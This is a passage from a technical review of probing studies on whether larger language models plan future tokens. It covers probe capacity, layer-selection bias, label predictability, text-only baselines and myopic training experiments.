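Difficulty is a property of the question, so a model can represent it without planning anything. Probe accuracy can evidently rise with size because larger models represent more about their input. Probe accuracy for a property of the response could rise for the same reason if that property can be predicted from the question.

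No trend with size is available for longer stretches of text, and *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) leaves the comparison of sizes to future work. It reconstructed upcoming paragraphs from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at the preceding paragraph break. Its better method came about as close to the real paragraph as Llama did when given only the paragraph's first five tokens. Outlines of whole documents were harder to recover. Their reconstructions matched even basic details in only 24% of cases, compared with more than half for single paragraphs. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph's topic was weak until the model reached the break.

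The table combines the trends with those from the earlier experiments. The measures differ too much to compare their slopes, and only some rows concern planning.

| Task family | Sizes | Measure | Trend with size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | GPT-3 Small and 0.3B | Mutual information with later choices | Equally fast decline | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
| Graph search | 1.6M to 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | Steps before failure | Three to five, then seven | Xu and colleagues |
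| Success in maths | 1.5B and 7B | Probe AUROC | Down or up, depending on decoding | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Success in programming | 3B and 7B | Probe AUROC | Flat | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Difficulty, human-rated | 60 models, up to 72B | Probe rank correlation | Modest rise | Lugoloobi and Russell |
| Difficulty, model-rated | Up to 70B or more | Probe rank correlation | Slight, noisy rise | Lugoloobi and Russell |
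| Response length | 1.5B to 72B | Probe rank correlation | Rise within four families | Dong and colleagues |
| Story animal | 0.6B to 72B | Probe F1 | Rise within four families, no steady rise in Qwen3 | Dong and colleagues; Hanna and Ameisen |
| Agreement | Qwen3, from 0.6B | Recall of the less common form | Rise at different sizes for each task | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Rhyme at the newline | 0.6B to 70B | Gap in probe accuracy | Rise in Gemma-3, clear only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 | Ma and Rui |

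## How probe capacity distorts comparisons between sizes

Probe scores depend on the probe as well as on the model. A larger model's probes usually have more weights, and researchers can choose from more layers. Either could raise the score even if the larger model plans no more than the smaller one. The score also can't measure how much information a hidden state contains about the response, because under greedy decoding almost any model's hidden states contain all of it.

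### The information is complete at every size

Suppose that each prompt produces a different hidden state h at its last token. Then, under greedy decoding:

1. The hidden state identifies the prompt.
2. The prompt determines the response.
3. The hidden state therefore determines the property.

The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and H(A | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which here is zero. The mutual information is therefore

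I(A; h) = H(A) − H(A | h) = H(A)

which is the largest value it can take. Nothing in this derivation depends on the model's size or on whether the model plans.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the same argument about grammar. A sentence and BERT's hidden states for it must contain the same amount of information about the sentence's grammar, because each can be computed from the other and computation can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

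Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs have different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard language models, except at parameter values that random initialisation and gradient descent have zero probability of reaching. They also compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the proof to each layer separately. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, he found identical states only after rounding the hidden states to 4 bits. After he adjusted for vector length, prompts were about equally well separated in small and large models.

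Recovering a prompt from its hidden states is a separate problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is only one correct answer and that computing it efficiently is the difficult part. An algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needs the hidden states at every position.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text from a single hidden state by training an adapter on 640,000 passages to pass that state to a second language model, which wrote out the text. This recovered about half the tokens in 16-token passages and a smaller share in longer ones, although the topic usually survived. Size made little difference within Llama, the only family they tested at two sizes. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.46 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48, while Gemma-7B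 scored 0.64.

The information argument also applies to the gap that Ma and Rui measured between the newline and the first token of the second line. Both positions come after the whole first line, so the hidden states at both determine the rhyme word, and neither position has more information about it at any model size. The gap can only reflect a difference in how easily a linear probe extracts the word.

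### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the predictor's limits into account. They start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a property is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(A | h) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log f(a | h)

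Here f(a | h) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true value a. H_V(A) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore the hidden state. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, it can be much smaller. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decoding the messages makes the information usable without adding to the total.

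Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property being probed is whether they have the same sign. The numbers determine the answer, but the best linear probe by this measure gives both answers a probability of one half. If a later layer adds the product of the two numbers as a third entry, a linear probe can get every case right. Usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while total information stays at 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

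A rising probe curve therefore tracks usable information. This is still relevant to planning, because a model's later layers also have limited means of extracting what they need. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is arranged so that later computation can use it. But even when a property is easy to extract, the model may never extract it.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, to estimate total information. That advice doesn't help with planning, because an unlimited probe would always be right, and its accuracy would be 100% for every model size. They suggest that future work should study ease of extraction instead.

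### Wider models have larger probes

A fair comparison of usable information requires the same family V for every model, but a linear probe on a wider hidden state belongs to a larger family. Ma and Rui's probes have one output for each vocabulary entry, so the number of weights in a probe is the vocabulary size times the width of the hidden state.

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
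| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 5,120 | 778 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1.05 billion |
| Gemma-3-27B | 262,208 | 5,376 | 1.41 billion |

The Qwen3 figure slightly exceeds its 151,669 tokens, presumably because some output-layer entries are unused. On Qwen3 1.7B, which has a width of 2,048, the same probe would have 311 million weights. Ma and Rui trained each probe on 1,000 couplets, so even this smaller probe has 311,000 weights per example. Gemma-3-27B is the smallest of the three models but has the largest probe because its vocabulary is so large.

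These counts exaggerate the probes' capacity. The training data contains at most 1,000 different correct words, and training only lowers the scores of all the others. Capacity also depends on how large the weights may become. Xu, Zhao and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information for one type of linear predictor with weights of limited size. The bound depends on the number of examples and the length of the vectors, but not on the number of dimensions.

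### What extra width does to accuracy

A probe with many more weights than examples can learn its training set by heart. For each label, a probe on a hidden state with d numbers has d weights and one offset. To give n training examples any chosen scores s for that label, it must satisfy n equations:

w · h_i + b = s_i, for i = 1, …, n

A linear probe on hidden states with d dimensions has d + 1 unknowns (d weights and a bias). If there are n examples, n is at most d + 1, and the hidden states are in general position (without coincidences such as three points on one line), the probe can give the examples any set of scores, so it can fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one. This is a special case of a result by Thomas Cover from 1965. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n such points into two labelled groups, and a linear classifier can produce all of them when n is at most d + 1, and exactly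 half when n is 2(d + 1).

Ma and Rui's probes could reach perfect training accuracy at every model size, because they had only 1,000 training examples and even Qwen3 0.6B has a width of 1,024. Extra width therefore can't increase memorisation in their study. It would have more effect in a study with several thousand training examples, which only a wide probe could memorise in full.

Researchers report accuracy on unseen examples, and there extra width can help or hurt. Suppose that n training examples come from two equally common classes, that each dimension has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that s is half the distance between the class averages. A simple linear probe that relies on the difference between the two averages in the training data has an accuracy of about

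Φ(s² / √(s² + d/n))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The term d/n comes from errors in estimating the averages, and it grows with each added dimension.

With 1,000 examples and s = 1, test accuracy is 76% at a width of 1,024. If the hidden state grows to 5,120 dimensions and the new ones contain only noise, accuracy falls to 66%. If the new dimensions separate the classes as well as the old ones do, s² grows fivefold and accuracy rises to 94%. Extra width raises accuracy only if the added dimensions contain enough information about the label to outweigh their noise, and that information may be about the prompt rather than a plan.

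A probe trained on limited data can miss information that the hidden states contain. In theory, BERT's hidden states contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for that word does. But in six of eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues estimated less information for BERT than for the fixed vectors. The largest shortfall was 4.2% of the total uncertainty, in Turkish, where they had almost 38,000 training words. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets are likely to miss even more information.

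Using the same training settings for every model may also favour larger ones. Ma and Rui trained each probe for about 320 updates (10 passes over the data in batches of 32). At their learning rate of 0.0001, the AdamW optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.0001 per update, so most weights can move by only about 0.03 in total. A label's score adds up contributions from every dimension of the hidden state, so these small weight changes can shift the score more if the hidden state is wider or has larger entries. Probes on small models may therefore have been less fully trained. Training every probe until its accuracy on separate data stops improving would remove this difference.

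### Choosing the best layer

For each model, Ma and Rui report the largest gap across layers. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of scores. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 50% in every layer and each layer is scored on 200 test couplets. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The table shows how high the best layer would score on average.

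| Layers | Example | Best score, independent errors | Best score, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Qwen3 0.6B | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| 64 | Qwen3-32B | 58.3% | 54.1% |
| 80 | Llama-3.1-70B | 58.6% | 54.3% |

An 80-layer model has an advantage of about 1.5 points over a 28-layer model if the errors at different layers are independent. In practice the errors are correlated, because each layer adds to the vector from the layer before and researchers test every layer on the same couplets. At a correlation of 0.75, the advantage is less than 1 point.

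The distortion is larger for a gap between two accuracies. With no true gap in any layer, the largest measured gap would average 0.10 with 28 independent layers and 0.12 with 80, about as large as the gap in Gemma-3 1B.

Ma and Rui calculated their confidence intervals at the selected layer, as if they had chosen it in advance, so the intervals do not account for this effect. They also had no third set of couplets for choosing the layer.

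Dong and colleagues set aside validation data and presumably used it to choose the layer and probe width, in which case luck in the selection does not inflate their test scores. But they write only that they report "the test scores for the best hyperparameters", which leaves the procedure unclear. If they instead chose the combination of layer and width with the best test score, luck could inflate the scores of larger models more, because an 80-layer model had 880 combinations to choose from and a 28-layer model had 308.

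### Controls for capacity and selection

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They assign every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the probe to predict it. The hidden states can't represent these random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well only because it memorises words will score well on both tasks and have low selectivity.

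Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for a new one. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is a good argument against using selectivity to pick a probe, but it is weaker when researchers use one kind of probe on several models to test whether the larger models' hidden states are easier to fit.

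Researchers could build a control task for couplets by assigning a random target word to each rhyme word, so that every first line ending in "fright" has the label "table". If accuracy on this control rose with model size as steeply as accuracy on the real task, the larger models might simply make "fright" easier to recognise. But high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control, would not establish that the model had planned its rhyme. A probe that detects the sound "-ight" could predict "night" after a rhyme word it had never seen in training, which would raise accuracy on the real task but not on the control.

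The story task is harder to control in this way because its prompts do not repeat. If each prompt had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen prompts, so control accuracy would stay at chance for every model size. Subtracting it would not change the comparison between sizes.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, also takes into account how many examples a probe needs. It measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender divides the labels into blocks. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

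L = n₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(label | hidden state, earlier blocks)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum covers all later labels.

Sending the labels for 600 stories with four equally common animals takes 1,200 bits without a probe. A probe that becomes accurate after 50 examples reduces that total much more than one that needs 400, even if both end up equally accurate. An oversized probe that fits noise makes confident mistakes on the next block of stories, and these add bits to the total. The result therefore depends less on the probe size and the amount of training data that the researchers happened to choose, but it still depends on how predictable each model's labels are.

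The most direct check on the effects of width and depth is to probe an untrained copy of the model. The copy has the same architecture but random parameters, so its probes are the same size and researchers have the same number of layers to choose from. They would run the prompts through the copy and keep the labels from the trained model's responses. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers randomly initialised models, so the copy's hidden states determine the prompt and therefore the trained model's response. Any advantage of the trained model must then come from how easily a probe can extract the information.

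If probe scores rose as steeply with model size on untrained copies of the models as on the trained ones, width and depth would be enough to explain the curve. A rise only on the trained models would have to come from training, but training also improves how a model represents the words and topics in its prompt, so the comparison would not isolate planning. Testing a predictor that sees only the prompt's text would help isolate it.

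Researchers can also reduce all hidden states to the same number of dimensions, say 1,000, so that every probe has the same number of inputs. If they keep only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, they could discard a plan that accounts for little of the variation. A random projection avoids that bias and roughly preserves the distances between hidden states. Either method may lose more from a wide hidden state than from a narrow one, which would put large models at a disadvantage. Researchers should therefore check whether the result holds for several target dimensions. Qwen3's 14B and 32B models can be compared without any projection because both have a width of 5,120. Probe width can't explain a difference in accuracy between them, although the 32B model has more layers.

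The bias from layer selection is the easiest to remove. Researchers can choose the layer on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another, or fix a relative depth in advance. Generating more couplets would be better than splitting Ma and Rui's 200 test couplets in half, which would raise the standard error of an accuracy from 3.5 to 5 points. A deeper model might still have a layer where the property really is easier to extract, and choosing the layer on separate data would not remove that advantage.

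### Are small probes enough?

Dong and colleagues' scores levelled off at 8 to 32 hidden units. This suggests that their results don't depend on very large probes, but it doesn't make the comparison between model sizes fair.

A probe's capacity depends on the width of the hidden state as well as the number of hidden units in the probe. Each unit has one weight for every number in the hidden state, so a 16-unit probe has twice as many input weights at a width of 8,192 as at 4,096. The plateau also comes from scores averaged over layers, which can hide a layer where a larger probe would help. The models in the main experiments all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a 1.5B model encodes the same property less linearly, it may need a probe with more hidden units. Plotting accuracy against the number of hidden units separately for each model size would show whether it does.

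Accuracy on unseen examples can plateau as a probe gets wider, even if the probe hasn't extracted all the relevant information. With limited training data, a wider probe may detect more complex patterns but also fit more noise, and the two effects can cancel out. More training examples might then move the plateau to a larger width.

Other results are stronger evidence that probe capacity is not the whole explanation. In Ma and Rui's test on ordinary text, probes with roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion weights could not beat simple token frequencies at a distance of eight tokens, so a large probe does not by itself produce high test accuracy. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story task on Qwen3 using probes with a fixed 64 hidden units, scores did not rise steadily with model size, although the hidden states became up to five times as wide. Extra width and depth therefore do not automatically produce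 a rising curve, though they may steepen one that has other causes.

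## How labels and dataset difficulty change with the model

Even with equally powerful probes, accuracy could rise with model size because the labels become easier to predict. A planning probe's labels come from the text its own model wrote, so the labels for an 8B model and a 70B model differ even on the same prompts.

### Why larger models may have easier labels

Larger models may follow instructions more consistently. Dong and colleagues count reasoning steps by searching each solution for markers such as "Step 1:". If a model uses the markers erratically, its step count depends on formatting as well as reasoning, and will be harder to predict with a probe. In the story task, they drop any response without an animal, which removes many prompts for a model that often ignores the instruction. They don't report how many responses they dropped for each model.

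Errors in automatic labelling can also raise a probe's measured accuracy. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied probes that predict whether an answer is correct, and found that labels based on keyword overlap can create an apparent internal signal because they depend partly on how the answer is worded. The paper reports that using two language models to judge the answers instead reduced the share counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

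A larger model's answers may also cluster on fewer options. Suppose one model spreads 600 stories evenly over four animals, while another writes 400 about rabbits, 100 about birds, 60 about foxes and 40 about squirrels. Always guessing the most common animal gives 25% accuracy for the first model and 67% for the second. Balancing the classes at 40 stories each removes this advantage but leaves the second model with only 160 stories.

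Hanna and Ameisen don't mention any balancing in their repeat of the story task. They averaged F1 over the animals, so always guessing "rabbit" would score only 0.2 in this example. But a fifth of the second model's stories would include only about eight squirrels, and those eight would determine a quarter of the score. Such small classes could partly explain why their Qwen3 results are uneven.

Balancing successes and failures also keeps different prompts for each model, as Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing Before Saying*. They studied whether a model's written reasoning would reach the right answer, and Llama-3.1-8B solved only 22% of their Olympiad problems. Balancing its results means discarding about 72% of its failures, while balancing those of a model that solves 80% means discarding 75% of its successes. The weaker model's probe then has to separate mostly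 easy problems from a wide range of harder ones, and the stronger model's probe mostly hard problems from a wide range of easier ones.

A model that is nearly always right makes too few errors to study. At 98% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it makes 20 mistakes, so a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has 40 examples, and a test set with one fifth of them has eight. Dong and colleagues left correctness out of their size comparison because of this shortage.

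As models make fewer real mistakes, faulty questions probably cause a larger share of the remaining errors. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work for which the dataset accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn to recognise such questions without any information about the answer the model will give.

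### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that four animals are equally common in the stories of a small model and a large one. For a share c of the prompts, a visible cue such as a pond or a farmyard fixes the animal. For the rest, the probe can't do better than guessing. A probe that detects only the cue then has an accuracy of

c + (1 − c) / 4

If the cue determines the animal for 50% of the small model's prompts, the probe scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. If the cue determines the animal for 80% of the large model's prompts, the same kind of probe scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%.

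Accuracy rises by 22.5 points with no difference in planning. The large model may only associate ponds with frogs more consistently when it names the animal. A classifier given only the prompt text can use the same cue, so its accuracy rises by the same amount.

Balanced classes do not prevent this. The labels have an entropy of 2 bits for both models because the four animals are equally common, but knowing the cue reduces the average uncertainty to 2(1 − c) bits, which is 1 bit for the small model and 0.4 bits for the large one. A fair comparison therefore has to match both how often each label occurs and how predictable the labels are from the text.

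### What text-only predictors achieve

Seo and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3 8B and 70B to predict whether each model would answer factual questions correctly. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that receives the question but not Llama's hidden states. They treat the difference between the two accuracies as the part of the probe's accuracy that comes from the model itself.

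| Dataset | Model | Always guessing "correct" (%) | Text only (%) | Probe (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 8B | 54.3 | 73.3 | 80.5 | 7.3 |
| ParaRel | 70B | 51.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 5.6 |
| Mintaka | 8B | 55.0 | 63.5 | 70.6 | 7.1 |
| Mintaka | 70B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.3 | 7.8 |

Probe accuracy rises with size on both datasets. On ParaRel, text-only accuracy rises more, so the difference between the two shrinks. On Mintaka, the difference grows by less than 1 point, which could easily be noise with 2,152 test questions. The larger model also answers more Mintaka questions correctly, which raises the accuracy of always guessing "correct" by 7 points.

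When Seo and colleagues trained on some subject areas and tested on others, the rise disappeared. Probe accuracy on ParaRel was 66.8% for the 8B model and 65.2% for the 70B model, and the advantage over the text-only predictor was about 12 points for both. On Mintaka, where they also removed yes-or-no and numerical questions, the advantage was 7.6 points at 8B and 7.2 at 70B. These results cover only two model sizes and concern correctness rather than planning, but they show that probe accuracy can rise with model size largely because of the questions.

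Afzal and colleagues compared probes with a BERT-based classifier before the model had written any of its reasoning. The classes were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B, BERT (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, probe (%) | Mistral-7B, BERT (%) | Mistral-7B, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

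The probes outperformed BERT in every comparison, by between 1.6 and 7.3 points. On the Olympiad problems, Llama's probe beat guessing by 26 points, and BERT beat it by 19. The two probed models are similar in size, so the results don't show a trend with size.

How well a text-only predictor performs also depends on the task. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. The wording of a reasoning task often shows how difficult it is, whereas success on a medical question depends more on whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

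Hidden-state probes can lose their advantage when the baselines are strong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictors that used features of the prompt, including the question's category. The probes were 2.4 points more accurate at predicting correctness overall and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure items. Both differences were within the noise. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, four simple features of the problem, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every hidden-state probe when the predictors had to transfer to new data.

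When a probe is applied partway through a response, the baseline should also use the text the model has written so far. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed hidden states after 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, but across questions it did not beat every predictor based on the visible text.

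Response length is closer to planning than correctness is, because length depends only on what the model writes. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that a model's own activations predict length better than separate predictors do. This could mean the activations contain information specific to the model. As *LEAP* (2026) notes, a hidden state reflects both the prompt and the model that will answer it. But separate predictors are often small, because they have to run with little compute. One of the text-only baselines in *OUTLETS* (2026) has 125 million parameters. A larger text encoder might close some of the gap.

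### Predicting one model's output from another's hidden states

A second language model is a stronger baseline than a small text encoder. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states, and others used a different model's hidden states for the same question. If the target's hidden states contain private information about its success, the probe trained on them should do better than the others.

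On full test sets, the probe on the target model had no reliable advantage over a probe on a second model. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on the second model could predict the target's success well by detecting signs that the second model would succeed. To remove this shortcut, the researchers also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

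The table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
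| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the two factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, each target model's own probe had a small advantage where the models disagreed, but it had none on the maths problems. Qwen3-32B had no greater advantage than the smaller models, although one larger model is too few to establish a trend.

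Testing on questions where the two models disagree may exaggerate the advantage. On these questions, any sign that the second model will succeed points to the wrong answer about the target, so the other probe may be using misleading information, not just less information. However, the procedure doesn't automatically produce an advantage, since none appeared in maths.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. When they did not see the answers, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and about equally good at predicting Llama's.

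The same approach would work for planning. Researchers could use the hidden states of a small and a large model to predict the animals chosen by each. In the invented example, probes that detect only the cue would give these results:

| Hidden states used | Small model's animals | Large model's animals |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 62.5% | 85% |
| Large model | 62.5% | 85% |

Here accuracy depends entirely on which model's animals the probe has to predict. If the large model's hidden states predicted both models' animals better, that would mean it represents the prompts in a more usable form. Only an extra advantage in predicting its own animals would point to information specific to the large model, such as a choice it had already made.

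### What the corrections could hide

When the text-only baseline is high, the probe has less room to improve on it. Suppose that in the invented example, the hidden state reveals the animal for half of the prompts without a cue. Probe accuracy is then 81.25% for the small model and 92.5% for the large one. The advantage over the text-only classifier falls from 18.75 to 7.5 points, although the hidden states are equally informative about the prompts without a cue. Dividing each advantage by the gap between the text-only accuracy and 100% gives 50% for both models. The same calculation with Seo and colleagues' figures gives 27% at 8B and 24% at 70B on ParaRel, and 19% and 23% on Mintaka, so there is still no consistent trend.

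A more serious problem is that a real plan may be predictable from the text. A good text-only predictor might guess "rabbit" from the carrot line that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. Subtracting the predictor's score from the probe's would then remove the evidence for a plan that the model used. The model may therefore still be planning even if the probe does no better than the predictor, and the size of any advantage the probe has depends on how good the predictor is.

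Using one model's hidden states to predict another model's response has a similar weakness. Two models trained on similar text may form the same plan, so the prediction could succeed even though both models plan. Testing only prompts where their responses differ would help, but those may be prompts where neither model has a settled choice.

Researchers can also match the prompts across sizes by keeping only those for which every model gave a usable response, and requiring the same set of animals for every model. If they balance the classes jointly, balancing won't select different prompts for different models. But this matching removes prompts that only the larger models can handle, where planning might differ most.

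To match predictability as well, they could take every 100 prompts in the large model's dataset and keep all 20 without a cue but only 20 of the 80 with one. The cue would then determine the animal for half of the prompts, as in the small model's dataset, and a probe that detects only the cue would score 62.5% on both. In real data, they could use a text-only classifier's confidence in place of the cue. This method would discard 60% of the large model's data, which may include prompts where the cue led the model to form a genuine plan.

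Labelling by repeated sampling would show how consistently a model chooses the same animal for each prompt. It would also give the average probability of the most likely animal, which is the upper limit on a probe's accuracy at predicting a single sampled response. If this limit rises with model size, researchers should compare each probe's accuracy with the limit for its model.

The ten samples that Dong and colleagues suggest may be too few to measure entropy well. With four likely animals, the estimate would be about 0.2 bits too low on average. Adjusting for consistency could also hide a real effect, because planning more may itself make a model's responses more consistent.

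### Gradual changes that look sudden

The choice of score can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden gains in ability came from scoring that gives credit only for entirely correct answers. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right 11% of the time. At 90% per token this rises to 35%, and at 95% to 60%.

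Hanna and Ameisen's recall scores have a similar threshold, because a model gets credit for "an" only when it is the most probable next token. Suppose that, for every description, the probability of "an" rises from 20% to 35%, 48%, 55% and 70% across five model sizes, and "a" has the remaining probability. Recall would be zero for the first three models and perfect for the last two. Probabilities differ between real descriptions, so recall would rise more gradually. But the steep rise in Hanna and Ameisen's "is" task, from failure at 1.7B to perfect recall at 8B, could still come from a more gradual change in probability. Plotting the average probability of the correct word at each model size would show whether it does.

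Du and colleagues later reported, in 2024, that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores. The same year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict partly because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Recall of "an" similarly depends on the probability the model gives to "a".

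Continuous scores can improve even when the model's output stays the same. If the probability of "an" rises from 1% to 20% while "a" takes the rest, a continuous score improves, but under greedy decoding the model still writes "a" every time. Reporting both kinds of score would show whether an internal change is large enough to affect what the model writes.

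## Whether training makes larger models compute for later tokens

Better probes and matched labels could show that larger models represent more about later text, but not why. A language model is first trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why its hidden states should contain anything about the tokens after that. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations.

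A model's internal state at one position could contain information useful for later tokens for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something that later positions will need, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Storing the sound "-ight" at the end of a couplet's first line would be pre-caching if the sound had no bearing on the first word of the second line. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes features because they help predict the next token, and those features happen to help with later tokens too. In a story about a trial, for example, representing the courtroom helps predict both the next word and "judge" ten words later. A probe could succeed in either case, so Wu and colleagues changed how the models learn in order to distinguish the two.

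### Removing the training signal from later tokens

A model's loss at a position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Training follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the total loss. The model uses the same parameters at every position, but the gradient can still be split by treating each position as if it had its own copy. Let g(i, j) be the effect on the loss at position j of changing only the copy at position i. The gradient is then

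Σ g(i, i) + Σ g(i, j), with j > i in the second sum

The first sum contains each position's effect on its own loss, and the second contains its effect on later losses, which a position can influence only through attention. For a sequence of 64 tokens, the first sum has 64 terms and the second has 2,016.

Myopic training drops the second sum. The model can still attend to earlier positions and use whatever it finds there, but training no longer adjusts the computation at those positions to make it more useful later. Any remaining benefit comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the resulting loss in performance:

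myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after ordinary training

A small gap means a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary model does little pre-caching. Pre-caching uses capacity that could have improved the current prediction, so an ordinary model may lose some accuracy at one position and gain slightly more at later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure how much accuracy a model loses at the current position.

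### Two tasks that reward pre-caching

In the first task, a two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each position it must output either the current number or, with probability p, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A marker in the input shows which output is due. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, but computing it immediately means a later position doesn't have to compute ten sines at once.

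The table shows the prediction error divided by p. Always answering zero would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums, but the ordinary models learned them well even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no later position uses a given sine.

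Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed the sine of each number as it read it. A linear probe couldn't have computed the sine from x on its own, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated. So in this task, the sine is decodable because the model needs it at later positions.

Wu and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

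| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary training (% correct) | Myopic training (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 and 8 | 99 | 26 |
| 7 and 4 | 96 | 60 |
| 8 and 5 | 6 | 5 |

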